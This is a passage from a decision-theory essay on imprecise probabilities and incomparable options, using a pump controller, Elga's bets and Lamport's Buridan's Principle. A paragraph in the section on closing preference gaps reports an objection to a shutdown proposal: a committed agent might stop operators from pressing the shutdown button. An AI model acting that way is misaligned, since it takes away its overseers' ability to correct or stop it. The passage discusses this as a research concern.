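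More than 100 robotaxis run by Baidu, a Chinese internet company, also stopped in the city of Wuhan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (1 April 2026). Some cars halted in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and some passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger read on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Police reported no injuries and attributed the stoppage to a "system malfunction" that they did not explain, so it is unclear whether the cars stopped by design or because the software failed. The report mentions no remedy, and Baidu had no immediate comment.

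### An agent that never learns

An agent that does nothing may learn nothing. *The Learning Trap*, a July 2026 entry in the competition that Thornley won, tests this with simulated agents. According to its authorship note, Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5 wrote the whole essay and the simulation code. The person who submitted it says they read both and reproduced the results. The code is public.

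In the main simulation, an agent has ten options of unknown value and a safe option that is always worth 0. The computer draws each unknown value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about half of these options are harmful. When the agent tries one, it sees a payoff equal to the option's true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. The simulation has 300 runs of 500 steps each.

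Three of the agents differ as follows:

- The precise Bayesian has a single prior. At each step it draws a possible value for each option from its current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw, or the safe option if no draw exceeds 0.
- The status-quo agent has a credal set of priors whose means run from −1.5 to 1.5. It tries an option only if that option's expected value is above 0 under every prior in the set.
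- The random picker has the same credal set, but picks at random among all the options that no other option dominates, including the safe one.

The Bayesian agent earned about 661 on average and the random picker about 670. This difference is too small to matter, and which of the two earned more depended on the random numbers used. An agent that knew the best option from the start would have earned about 770. The status-quo agent never tried anything in the 300 runs and earned 0.

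The status-quo agent's result follows from the set-up, and no simulation was needed to find it. Suppose the agent has tried an option n times and its payoffs add up to S. Under the most pessimistic prior, the option's expected value is

(S − 6)/(n + 4).

This is above 0 only if S is greater than 6. But S stays at 0 until the agent tries the option, which it won't do until S is greater than 6. All 300 runs therefore give the same result.

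The random picker escapes paralysis because it tries options without needing them to look good first. At the start, each option's expected value ranges over 3 units across the priors. After n tries the range is 12/(n + 4), so twenty tries reduce it to 0.5. The agent can then start ruling options out. It begins with eleven undominated options, has fewer than two on average by step 100, and ends with one.

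*The Learning Trap* concludes that incomparability does almost no harm and that the damage comes from defaulting to the status quo. The comparison supports this for the simulated setting, since the two imprecise agents have the same beliefs. But a precise agent can also get trapped. If it started with an expected value of −0.1 for every option and always took the highest expected payoff at the next step, it would choose the safe option forever. The simulated Bayesian avoids this because drawing values at random makes it experiment. An agent gets trapped when it judges each act only by its immediate payoff and has no other source of evidence. A controller that can run a diagnostic, or read the records of other stations, could stay at N for a while and still learn.

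The random picker also benefits because it can try a harmful option, lose a little and never use it again. In the essay's harsher version, options are harmful on average and the noise is greater, but both learning agents still come out well ahead. Neither version includes an act that the agent can't undo, whereas at the pumping station a random picker might replace the valve on its first try.

Another simulation in the essay removes all feedback. The agent chooses once between two acts with equal and opposite values, such as 0.7 and −0.7, and never sees the result. One agent makes a best guess about which act is better, without any evidence, and another tosses a coin. Over 200,000 draws, both averaged about 0.001, which is indistinguishable from 0. This result also follows from the set-up, because the guess has no connection to the truth. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about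 cases of this kind.

The coin toss in that simulation has the same average value as doing nothing, so it only adds variation. But at the pumping station, a fair toss between the two repairs is always better than doing nothing (N). So whether an uninformed choice is better than inaction depends on the value of inaction, even when the agent will never find out if it chose well.

### How long exploring takes to pay off

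The essay's last model asks when an agent should leave a familiar activity to try an unfamiliar one. The familiar activity pays 1 per step for T steps. With probability r, the unfamiliar one turns out to be good and pays 2 per step. Otherwise the agent suffers a single loss of c, wastes one step and goes back to the familiar activity. Exploring gains T if the unfamiliar activity is good and loses c + 1 if it is bad, so it is worthwhile on average when

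r > (c + 1)/(c + 1 + T),

which is roughly c/(c + T). With c at 50, the essay gives these thresholds:

| Steps available (T) | Lowest r at which exploring pays |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.09 |

Suppose the agent knows only that r lies between 0.15 and 0.9. With 500 steps, exploring beats staying at home under every distribution in its credal set, even though the first attempt may well go badly. Maximality therefore rules out staying at home, and the agent doesn't need a best guess. The essay's broader argument is that plans can be comparable even when single acts are not.

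DiGiovanni replied that he had never favoured inaction. His claim that impartial concern gives no reason to prefer any decision applies to inaction too, and a person may still have other reasons for choosing. The entrant accepted that DiGiovanni's essays don't lean strongly towards inaction, but still thinks the evidence we could gain by acting is a reason to act. On DiGiovanni's view, then, a controller that stays at N whenever its acts are incomparable is following a default that its designer added.

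He made two further objections to the model of exploration. An agent that explores may discover some new considerations but not all those that determine whether its acts do more good than harm. The agent also doesn't know T. In the example with r between 0.15 and 0.9, exploring is better throughout only if T is more than 289. If T could be anything from 250 to 500, staying at home is better at one end of the range and exploring is better at the other, so the two plans are incomparable again. A long enough horizon does outweigh any finite loss, as the essay had argued, but the agent has to know that its horizon is long enough.

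Both objections are strong for a donor trying to affect the distant future, who may never learn what a donation did. They are weaker for a pump controller, because the fault alarm either clears or keeps sounding after a recalibration, and the operator knows roughly how many years the station will run. The value of c is harder to supply, since a first attempt that floods the pump room could do more damage than later repairs would ever make up for.

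## Keeping tie-breaks consistent over a sequence of choices

A tie-breaker can choose acceptably every time it runs and still produce a bad series of choices. Suppose the pump controller, with p between 0.25 and 0.75, is choosing only between the two repairs, and the supplier offers a discount worth 1 on a new valve until noon. The discounted replacement is incomparable with recalibrating the sensor (B), so the controller may decline it. In the afternoon the controller chooses again between recalibrating and replacing the valve at full price (A), which are also incomparable, so it may replace the valve. It would then have paid full price for a repair it could have had at a discount. A controller that tosses a fair coin at each stage does this on a quarter of such days.

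In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) used a similar case to argue that a perfectly rational agent always has a single probability distribution. In his case, the agent's probability p for a proposition H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, and the agent knows it will be offered two bets, one right after the other.

| Choice | If H is true | If H is false | Expected gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
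| Bet against H | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25p | −5 to 12.5 |
| Bet on H | 15 | −10 | 25p − 10 | −7.5 to 10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each bet is incomparable with refusing it, so a permissive rule lets the agent refuse each one. But if the agent refuses both, it gives up a sure gain of 5. It cares only about money and learns nothing about H between the offers. Elga therefore holds that refusing both is irrational, and admits that he has no further argument for this. *Combining Bets* (2008), an earlier blog post, used bets with the same stakes to draw the milder conclusion that an agent may refuse either bet but not both.

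### The rules Elga rejects

Elga looks for a decision rule that forbids refusing both bets but still lets an agent refuse either one when it is offered alone. Permissive rules such as Levi's allow the agent to refuse both. Levi accepted this because he thought that an agent has no duty to use the same distribution in two different decisions, and that such a duty would make its probability judgements too rigid.

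Elga originally counted the worst-case rule among the permissive rules, but withdrew this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). An agent that follows the worst-case rule and looks ahead will take both bets. If it has taken the bet against H, it will add the bet on H, because this raises its lowest expected total from −5 to 5. If it has refused the bet against H, it will also refuse the bet on H, whose lowest expected gain is −7.5. It therefore takes the first bet, since taking it leads to 5 and refusing it leads to 0. This result requires the agent to include the bets it already holds in its calculation, because it would refuse both bets if it evaluated each separately.

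An agent that ranks bets by the midpoints of their ranges also takes both. Elga rejects this rule for the reason Vinding's critics gave, which is that it brings back the precision the credal set was meant to avoid.

Elga considers three other proposals. On the first, choosing narrows the agent's credal set. An agent that refuses the bet against H drops every distribution that favoured taking it. This leaves p between 0.6 and 0.8, so the agent takes the bet on H. Elga objects that, by the same reasoning, someone who puts on a rain poncho should become confident that it will rain, although their clothes are no evidence about the weather.

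On the second proposal, an agent that refuses the first bet also plans to take the second, and keeps to the plan. On the third, a sequence of choices can be irrational even though each choice in it is rational. Elga makes the same objection to both. Sally could be offered the bet on H after refusing the bet against H, or without ever having been offered the bet against H. Taking the bet on H has the same consequences in both situations, as does refusing it, and she cares only about those consequences. Elga concludes that rationality can't permit her to refuse in one situation and forbid it in the other. He also finds it implausible that breaking a plan is irrational in itself.

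### Choosing plans and remembering choices

Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with a credal set can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The most direct way to do this is to compare whole plans before the first offer. Taking both bets is better than taking neither at every p, so maximality rules out refusing both. It permits the other three plans because taking only the bet against H is best when p is below 0.4, taking only the bet on H is best when p is above 0.6, and taking both is best in between. An agent that picks one of these plans and carries it out is called resolute.

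Elga's objection is strong when applied to what Sally has reason to do after the first offer has passed. It is weaker when applied to a designer, who chooses the software before any bet is offered. Software that refuses both bets is worse than software that takes both, whatever p is, so the designer has a reason to rule out refusing both, even if the agent has no separate reason to comply with that restriction later.

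To plan, an agent has to know something about future offers. In a comment on Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Thornley gives a rule that relies on memory instead. Under this rule, an agent that has turned down an option never settles on another that it ranks strictly lower. If the controller has declined the discounted valve, it can't replace the valve at full price in the afternoon, so it recalibrates the sensor. Under a companion rule, the agent never settles on an option if it will later be able to get one that it strictly prefers.

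Thornley named his approach after Caprice, a rule proposed by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. Caprice lets an agent make any choices as long as a single distribution in its credal set supports all of them. Refusing the bet against H requires p to be at least 0.6, and refusing the bet on H requires it to be at most 0.4, so no distribution supports both refusals.

Weatherson's rule can forbid sequences that Thornley's permits. Suppose the pump controller turns down replacing the valve in favour of reduced flow (C), and later turns down recalibration in favour of reduced flow. The first choice requires p to be at most 0.4 and the second requires it to be at least 0.6, so the two choices together break Weatherson's rule. They don't break Thornley's, because neither repair is better than reduced flow at every p. (If the controller could have tossed a coin between the repairs, Thornley's rule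 would forbid them too.)

The rules also differ when offers come as a surprise. If Elga's agent did not know a second bet was coming, it never knowingly passed up a sure 5. Thornley compares this agent with someone who failed to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. Weatherson's rule still forbids the two refusals, because it depends only on whether a single distribution supports both.

### Petersen's decision principle

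*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be invulnerable, meaning that its preferences never force it into a sure loss and never permit it to accept a sure loss or forgo a sure gain. Petersen's decision principle, Dynamic Strong Maximality, builds on a rule for single choices from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015). The agent rejects any plan that it ranks below another available plan or equal to a rejected one. It may then pick any remaining plan that it did not rank below another remaining plan earlier in the sequence. This last condition has the same effect as Thornley's memory rule.

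The agent's preferences can't form a cycle that contains a strict preference, but they don't have to be complete or even transitive. Preferences that require agreement across a credal set never form such a cycle, but the preferences of the controller that used the crew's time as a second criterion did.

Petersen's results cover three ways of choosing over time.

| Way of choosing | What the agent does | When it avoids dominated plans |
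|---|---|---|
| Naive | Picks a plan, then reconsiders at every step | If the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards |
| Sophisticated | Predicts its later choices and works backward from them | In general, including when that probability does depend on the agent's plans |
| Resolute | Picks a plan once and carries it out | Always, by construction |

Bradley's original rule is not enough for a sophisticated agent, because an agent that solves backward compares only the plans that meet at each step. An agent that never looks ahead has a weaker guarantee. Under certainty, its preferences can't force it into a loss, but they may permit one.

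The proofs assume precise probabilities, so they cover only gaps that come from the agent's values. They don't directly cover the pump controller, whose gaps come from its beliefs.

### Whether the gaps close over time

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them. In their example, two people are sharing a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. One vetoes every swap from mushroom to anchovy and the other vetoes every swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they may be stuck with mushroom. They could agree to let each of these swaps through with some probability, chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only overall change is that they sometimes get pepperoni, which both prefer, instead of mushroom. The pair then behaves as if it had a complete ranking of toppings.

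Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such gaps are unstable. This would undermine Thornley's shutdown proposal, which relies on them.

Thornley replies that the argument assumes an agent that judges each swap in isolation. An agent that looks ahead can accept anchovy to get pepperoni, without completing its preferences. An agent that can't look ahead doesn't know that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change. He grants that a designer or a training process might fill the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences.

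Even that doesn't always help. Suppose a short-sighted controller replaces the valve with probability q and otherwise recalibrates it. One of the two repairs is later discounted, each with probability 0.5, and the controller misses the discount if it has already chosen that repair. It therefore misses a discount with probability 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.5 whatever q is. If the discount is on replacement with probability 0.6, always recalibrating reduces the chance of a miss to 0.4, but no fixed preference between the repairs can reduce it further.

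Wentworth answers that agents seldom know which offers will come, which is easy to miss in small examples where most offers have no chance of occurring. Thornley says that an agent can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery. If a better swap has a 50% chance of appearing later and the agent would take it with probability r, accepting the first swap gives it a 0.5r chance of the better option. But he concedes that such an agent may be indifferent to completing its preferences, and that he has not found a way to prevent this. This matters for shutdown because an agent with that indifference may lose its preferential gaps.

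A commenter on the essay also worried that a rule based on memory fills the gaps by itself, because each choice constrains later ones. Suppose Elga's agent receives a series of offers of a ticket that pays 100 if H is true. The first costs 45, which matches the middle of the agent's range. Under Weatherson's rule, buying it requires p to be at least 0.45 and refusing it requires p to be at most 0.45, so either choice halves the range. If each later price is in the middle of what is left, seven offers reduce the range from 0.7 to less than 0.006. Although its evidence has not changed, the agent now has to price these tickets almost as exactly as an agent with a single probability, at a price determined by its tie-breaks. This is the rigidity that Levi objected to. Thornley's rule has the same effect here, because an agent that has refused a ticket at one price can't later buy one at a higher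 price.

Petersen calls the closing of preference gaps "trammelling" and argues that it has limits. He distinguishes what an agent may choose from what it does choose. A mule that can't compare hay with water has to walk towards one of them, and an observer can then predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that the mule ever preferred that option. If the agent knows all the sequences it might face, the same plans are permissible at the start however many choices they contain.

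Gaps can close when the agent discovers options it had not considered. For sequences without chance events, Petersen proves that the choice stays arbitrary among options that are incomparable with each other and that no other option beats. If comparability is transitive, he also gives a minimum number of such options. Comparability isn't transitive at the station with the spreading leak, where recalibration and reduced flow both beat doing nothing but are incomparable with each other. The proof guarantees only that arbitrary choices exist. In the ticket example, the agent's choice is still arbitrary, but only over a very narrow range of prices.

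Wentworth objects that the agent's actions matter for shutdown. If the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as though its preferences were complete, all the trammelling happens at once. It might act to ensure that someone presses the shutdown button if its plan ends that way, or stop the operators from pressing it if the plan ends without a press. Petersen's theorems don't rule this out, because they concern which plans are permissible, not what an agent will do to protect the one it has picked.

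### Paying to avoid information

Learning can widen an agent's credal set, as in White's painted coin example. This is called dilation. If the agent's tie-breaker works badly with the wider range, the agent can have a reason to avoid learning.

Suppose a scheduling system has tossed a fair coin and booked either the valve crew or the sensor crew, but the controller doesn't know which. The booked crew is the right one with a probability of exactly 0.5, whatever p is, so letting it go ahead has an expected utility of 50. If the controller asks and learns that the valve crew is coming, that crew is the right one only if the valve is at fault, so the probability that the right crew is coming widens from 0.5 to the range from 0.25 to 0.75. Learning that the sensor crew is coming has the same effect.

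Under the worst-case rule, a controller that has asked will cancel the crew and reduce the flow, just as it abandons a repair after its own coin has landed. A controller that predicts this values asking at 40 and not asking at 50, so it will pay any fee below 10 to keep the booking secret. If the fee is 5, the controller ends up with 45, although it could have asked for free and let the crew go ahead, which is worth 50 at every p.

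*Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences* (Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho, 2010) gives an example adapted from Seidenfeld with the same structure and the same range for p. With its figures multiplied by a hundred, an agent can pay 40 to fix its bet before a coin lands, for a net value of 10, or pay 35 to choose afterwards. The best plan for choosing afterwards has a net value of 15. But once the coin has landed, the worst-case rule selects a safe act with a net value of about 5, so an agent that foresees this pays 40 to fix its bet beforehand. Elga notes in his errata that the worst-case rule can require an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, and credits the point to Seidenfeld and Yoaav Isaacs.

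The worst-case rule doesn't make the controller avoid all information. Suppose the earlier diagnostic, which tripled the odds of a valve fault, is right three times out of four whichever part is faulty. The repair it indicates has a lowest expected utility of 50, so the controller carries it out instead of reducing the flow. Before the test, the plan to run it and carry out the indicated repair has an expected utility of 75 at every p, and the controller will give up some utility to run the test. The booking is different because it provides no information about the fault.

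A controller that breaks ties with a best guess of p = 0.5 expects 50 from the crew whether or not it asks, so it has no reason to pay to avoid learning the answer. A worst-case controller can avoid the fee by committing, before it asks, to let the crew go ahead.

Maximality alone may not settle whether to buy information. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take a waterproof. Taking it is worth 10 in rain and 15 in dry weather, while leaving it is worth 5 in rain and 20 in dry weather. The walker can first buy a newspaper with a forecast. With precise probabilities, the walker should buy the newspaper if it costs less than 1.2. The credal set contains every mixture that gives weight 0.9 to those probabilities and 0.1 to an arbitrary distribution. With this set, the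 walker should buy below 0.58 and refuse above 1.58. Between these prices, maximality permits buying the newspaper and following the forecast, or not buying it and either taking or leaving the waterproof, so whether the walker gets the forecast depends on the tie-breaking rule.

### Computing the plans left open

A plan specifies an act for every situation that might arise. If every path through a decision tree contains n choices between two acts, there are at least 2ⁿ plans, which is over a million for twenty choices. Backward induction avoids listing them all. It starts with the last decisions, removes the acts that the decision rule rejects there, and works back to the first.

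With precise probabilities, a program can replace each solved decision with its highest expected utility. No single number contains enough information when the agent has a credal set, so Huntley and Troffaes keep a set of partial plans at each decision, combine them at the previous step and apply the choice rule again. Assuming that every distribution in the credal set gives each state a positive probability, they prove that this produces the same list as comparing every complete plan at the start, for both maximality and E-admissibility.

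Backward induction can miss a better plan under the worst-case rule. In the crew example, a controller that has to ask solves the last decision first and keeps only reduced flow, so it never considers asking and then letting the crew go ahead. It finds a plan worth 40 and misses one worth 50 at every p.

It also fails for interval dominance. Kikuti and colleagues give a decision tree in which this rule rules out an act at a later decision but not a complete plan that includes it. However, Huntley and Troffaes prove that backward induction with interval dominance never removes a maximal plan. Troffaes's advice to use interval dominance only as a first filter therefore also applies to sequences of decisions.

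Even when backward induction works, it may not save much computation. If a chance event leads to three different decisions with two partial plans left at each, the program has to consider eight combinations. A wide credal set increases the number of combinations because the rule removes fewer partial plans. Each comparison may also involve products of unknown probabilities, which makes the optimisation hard. Kikuti and colleagues show that the optimisation reduces to linear programming if the designer specifies the limits on each event's probability separately.

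The output is a list of complete plans, and a designer can't safely convert it into a list of permitted acts for each step. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, call a solution subtree perfect if the choices it permits in a later part of the problem don't depend on the larger problem. They show that a rule needs a complete ranking to guarantee subtree perfectness.

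Under maximality and E-admissibility, every step of a permitted plan is permissible when considered by itself, but steps that are each permissible can combine into a plan that is not permitted. This happens with the discounted valve. In the afternoon, replacing the valve at full price is permissible if the controller considers only the remaining options, but in the morning no permitted plan involves declining the discount and then paying full price. A controller that stores the permitted acts for each step separately could still follow that sequence.

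### What an auditor would see

A controller that commits to a plan should record the plan before its first act. If maximality selected the plan, each step will also pass an auditor's check by itself. If the worst-case rule selected it, some steps will look like errors. For example, the auditor might find that the controller let the valve crew go ahead, with a lowest expected utility of 25, when it could have had 40 from reduced flow. The auditor would need the recorded plan to understand why. A plan can also fail when something happens that it didn't cover, such as a tool breaking. If the controller then makes a new plan without considering what it has already turned down, it can end up paying full price for the valve after all.

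A controller that stores its past tie-breaks has to record the options it declined as well as the acts it performed. It may then act differently on two days with identical readings and menus, because it had declined a discount on one of them. Elga found this difference unacceptable in Sally's case, but the log at least lets an auditor check the reason for it. If a restart erases the log, the protection disappears without any visible error. If the log never expires, an arbitrary choice from years ago can still restrict the controller, so the designer has to define when a sequence ends. At the station, the natural point is when the fault clears, because the next fault may have a different probability of being in the valve.

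A controller that decides afresh each time needs no log to operate, but each of its decisions may pass inspection even when the series as a whole is a poor choice. The auditor therefore has to add up the results of the whole series and check whether another available series would have been better at every p. With the discounted valve and a fair coin at each stage, the auditor would flag about a quarter of the days. A controller that uses the same single best guess for p throughout avoids the problem, even without a log. It would rank the discounted replacement above the full-price one in the morning and could not reverse its preference between the repairs in the afternoon.

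The best choice for the pump controller is probably a log that lasts until the fault clears. It takes little storage, works when offers arrive unexpectedly, and lets the controller break the tie differently for the next fault. But it can't prevent a worst-case controller from paying to keep the crew booking secret, because that controller hasn't turned anything down when it pays. To prevent this, the designer has to make the controller compare complete plans and bind it to the one it chooses.

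## Deciding before a deadline

A plan or a log of declined options helps only if the controller picks an act in time, and at the station it has about a minute. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport argues in *Buridan's Principle* (2012) that no physical device can guarantee meeting such a deadline, even when two acts are so close that either would do and the device may choose arbitrarily. His principle is that a device can't make a discrete decision within a bounded time if the decision depends on an input with a continuous range of values. A bounded time is a fixed time that is long enough for every possible input.

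### The continuity proof

The principle takes its name from Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century French philosopher, and from the story of an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Suppose the bales are at 0 and 1, and A_t(x) is the position at time t of an ass that started at x. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1.

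Lamport's one substantial assumption is that A_t(x) is continuous in x, so a small enough change in where the ass starts makes only a small change in where it is at time t. A continuous function that equals 0 at one end and 1 at the other takes every value in between, so some starting points leave the ass between the bales at time t. By continuity, nearby starting points do too, so there is a range of them. The argument works for any t, including the time it takes an ass to starve.

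The proof doesn't depend on how the ass chooses. An ass that favours the right-hand bale still has starting points from which it fails to choose in time, but they are further to the left.

Suppose low pressure readings at the pumping station move a selector to 0, which means recalibrate the sensor (B), and high readings move it to 1, which means replace the valve (A). For any deadline, some readings leave the selector between 0 and 1 when time runs out. These readings lie near the point where the controller has no preference, so it would lose little by making either repair, but it does lose by making neither.

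Lamport's modern example is a driver who stops at a railway crossing without a gate. A driver who arrives early enough crosses before the train, and one who arrives after the train has reached the crossing waits. By continuity, for some arrival times in between, the car is on the track when the train comes. The driver would start to cross, hesitate, and perhaps switch between the brake and the accelerator several times. Lamport says it is an open question whether this has caused real accidents, since investigators are unlikely to find a cause they have never considered.

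### How long a close decision takes

The proof shows that delays have no upper limit, but not how common long delays are. For that we need a model of the device. Near a balance point, many devices push away from it at a rate proportional to their distance from it, as a ball does near the top of a hill. An offset x then grows to x·exp(t/τ) after time t, where τ is the time the offset takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. If the device has decided once the offset reaches a threshold L, the decision takes

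τ·ln(L/|x|).

| Starting offset as a share of L | Time to decide |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 2.3τ |
| One thousandth | 6.9τ |
| One millionth | 13.8τ |
| One million-millionth | 27.6τ |

Each tenfold reduction in the offset adds 2.3τ to the decision time, so the time grows without limit as x approaches zero. But very small offsets are rare. If starting offsets are spread evenly between −L and L, the device is still undecided at time t only when |x| is below L·exp(−t/τ), which is a share exp(−t/τ) of cases. A device with a τ of one second misses a one-minute deadline about once in 10²⁶ decisions, while a device with a τ of ten seconds misses it about once in 400.

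### Metastability in circuits

Computer engineers met the problem in practice. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit and samples its input at each tick of a clock. If the input changes just as the flip-flop samples it, its internal voltages can end up near the balance point between 0 and 1. Engineers call this metastability. *Metastability and Synchronizers* (Ginosar, 2011) derives the exponential growth above from a simple model of the circuit.

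The failure rate follows in two steps. Let W be the length of the vulnerable window around each tick, f the number of ticks per second, and g the number of times the input changes per second. If the changes are unrelated to the clock, a share W·f of them fall in a window, so the flip-flop becomes metastable W·f·g times per second. Each time, it has a probability of exp(−t/τ) of still being metastable after time t. If the next circuit reads the result at that point, the mean time between failures is

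exp(t/τ)/(W·f·g).

Suppose τ is 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), W is 20 picoseconds, the clock ticks one billion times per second and the input changes 100 million times per second. The flip-flop then becomes metastable two million times per second.

| Time allowed to settle | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|
| 200 picoseconds | About 4 minutes |
| 400 picoseconds | About 3,700 years |
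| 1,000 picoseconds (one tick) | About 4 × 10²⁹ years |

The mean time between failures also falls exponentially as the designer allows less time. In an example from *Metastability*, a set of University of Washington course slides, it is 25 million years with a clock of 10 million ticks per second. Doubling the clock rate cuts it to 1.33 seconds. Low voltage and extreme temperatures can also make τ much longer. As a rule of thumb, Kinniment (2009) suggests allowing about 35τ for one failure per century in a single circuit.

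The usual protection is a synchronizer, a chain of flip-flops in which each samples the previous one a tick later, so that the first has time to settle. In one of Ginosar's harsher cases, with a τ of 100 picoseconds, the average time to failure is minutes for a chain of two flip-flops, about a month for three, and 1,000 years for four. The chain delivers a clean 0 or 1, but some uncertainty remains because the new value may arrive a tick later than it otherwise would.

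When a synchronizer fails, the fault can be hard to recognise. Lamport describes a voltage halfway between 0 and 1, which some circuits read as 0 and others as 1. Ginosar says the output almost always looks like a proper 0 or 1, but may change later than it should. He describes a spacecraft that had run for a year of tests without a glitch before its power supply burned out. Two synchronizers had read the same input in parallel and produced different outputs, so the logic switched on too many units at once.

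A designer might instead drop the deadline and let the circuit wait until it settles. Lamport regards this as a possible solution, though a computer that waits for a signal can hang if a faulty part loses it. In *Newtonian Arbiters Cannot be Proven Correct*, Mendler and Stroup prove that even unlimited time does not give perfect reliability. They consider an arbiter, a device that grants one of two processors the use of a shared connection. Either processor may request the connection at any time. If only one keeps requesting it, that processor must eventually get it, and if both do, one of them must. The arbiter may not withdraw a grant while the request lasts. They show that any continuous device that meets these conditions will grant both requests in some pairs. If the station's two repair programs shared one maintenance crew through such a device, both could be granted the crew at the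 same time.

### Why "if undecided" moves the problem

Lamport argues that adding a fallback does not remove the problem. If the controller is to perform one of the fallbacks described earlier, such as reducing the flow (C), whenever it has not singled out an act, it has to decide whether it has singled one out, which is also a yes-or-no question about a continuous quantity.

A credal set moves the problem to new boundaries. Suppose the pressure reading fixes m, the midpoint of the controller's interval for p, and the interval extends 0.1 to either side. When m is above 0.6, p is above 0.5 throughout the interval, and only A is left open. When m is below 0.4, only B is left open. In between, both repairs stay open and the controller reduces the flow. A controller that used m as its best guess had one balance point, at 0.5, but this one has two, at 0.4 and 0.6. A reading that puts m close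 to 0.6 can leave the controller stuck between replacing the valve and reducing the flow. Adding another fallback for that case would create further boundaries.

Lamport's note on the history of *Buridan’s Principle* points out a similar flaw in a 2008 proposal to decide very close elections by tossing a coin. The proposal was meant to prevent lawsuits over the exact count, but the parties could still sue over whether the count was close enough for a toss.

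A designer can do better by giving up either the sharp choice or the deadline. Lamport describes a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road, who has to pass it on the left or the right. At a constant speed, some starting positions lead into the tree. But the driver can slow down more the closer the car's course comes to the tree, and stop completely if the course leads straight into it. The car then never hits the tree, although the driver may, very rarely, sit in front of it for a long time. A pump controller could likewise lower the flow smoothly as m approaches 0.5 and take as long as it needs to choose a repair. Both methods work only if waiting is tolerable, and stopping can itself do harm. An aircraft can't stop, and Lamport shows that some starting positions lead it into a stationary balloon even if it is free to turn, climb or dive.

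If the controller can't adjust the flow smoothly, it can reduce the flow as soon as the alarm sounds and keep it reduced until it chooses a repair. A choice can still come just too late, but if the controller is still undecided when the deadline passes, its fallback of reduced flow is already in place.

### What randomness changes

Noise can't be relied on to break the deadlock, though people who hear of the principle often answer that it will, as small vibrations knock a ball off a knife edge. Lamport agrees that nobody could balance the ball on purpose, but if it lands at random, vibrations are as likely to keep it on the edge as to knock it off. Noise therefore prevents only deliberate starvation. Ginosar says that thermal noise in a flip-flop is much larger than the tiny offsets that cause the longest delays. An engineer can't predict how long a particular case will last and has to work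 with probabilities.

Noise also doesn't fully protect against sabotage. Kinniment warns that inputs can be "malicious" and cause metastability every time. With the illustrative values, only one change in fifty falls in the vulnerable window by chance. If every change fell in it, failures would be fifty times as frequent, and allowing 400 picoseconds would give a mean time between failures of about 75 years instead of 3,700. An attacker who could also aim close to the balance point would do more damage. Lamport reports that a test circuit designed to find that point can keep a device undecided for milliseconds, although the device normally decides within a microsecond.

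A random tie-breaker helps only if the controller uses it whenever the alarm sounds, so that the pressure reading no longer affects the choice of repair. A controller that tosses a coin only when the repairs are close first has to decide whether they are close. The random device can have the same problem, since a coin can land on its edge, and a circuit that makes random bits from electrical noise has to turn a continuous voltage into a 0 or a 1. A generator that computes its output from a stored number avoids this problem.

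### Doubts about continuity, and consequences for blame

The proof depends on the assumption of continuity, which Lamport concedes no experiment of finite precision can establish. An experiment also can't show that a decision would take forever, since a device that hasn't decided within a week might still decide within a year. He therefore reads the principle as a warning that a decision may, in rare cases, take far longer than expected, which is enough for an engineer's purposes.

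Quantum mechanics raises a more specific doubt, because measuring an electron's spin gives only "up" or "down" and so seems to offer a discrete answer in a fixed time. Lamport considers a device in which a changing signal sets an electron's spin and a magnet then deflects the electron towards one of two detectors. For the answer to arrive by a fixed time, the electron has to start within a limited region. By the uncertainty principle, its speed then has no upper limit, so there is some chance that it will fly between the detectors before the magnet has deflected it enough. Lamport admits that this example is not a general proof. For computer circuits, James Anderson and Mohamed Gouda argued in 1991 that the problem arises even without assuming continuity.

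If the principle also applies to people, nobody is certain to make up their mind in time. This matters for the old philosophical debate about whether a rational agent may simply pick one of two equal bales, because an agent permitted to pick may still fail to do so before the deadline. It also suggests a difference between blame for acts and blame for omissions, since someone who failed to act may have been stuck in indecision through no fault of their own, whereas someone who acted got past it. Philosophers usually treat weakness of will, in which a person fails to do what they judge best, as irrational, but a person who misses a deadline despite their own judgement may only have been slow to settle. If a theory requires an agent with given probabilities to make a particular choice by noon, the agent may have no way to be sure of complying.

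I don't think this excuses controller designers much. The principle guarantees that failures are possible, but the designer decides how much time to allow. A designer who allows 6τ when 60τ was available is responsible for most of the resulting failures.

### Where the risk sits in a software agent

Lamport explains why the principle doesn't rule out digital computers, even though every step of a program involves discrete choices made in a fixed time. The voltages that represent 0 and 1 lie in two separate ranges, and the computer doesn't read a stored bit while it is changing, so the input to each step is not continuous.

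Once the pump controller has stored its readings as numbers, it can compare 0.5000001 with 0.5 as quickly as it can compare 0.9 with 0.5. If the numbers are equal, the program does what the programmer specified for that case. The risk lies in the sampler, which turns an outside signal into stored bits. It includes the converter that measures the pressure and the circuit that receives the operator's messages. With the values used above, one tick of settling time makes the chance of failure there negligible, and a controller with a minute to act has billions of ticks.

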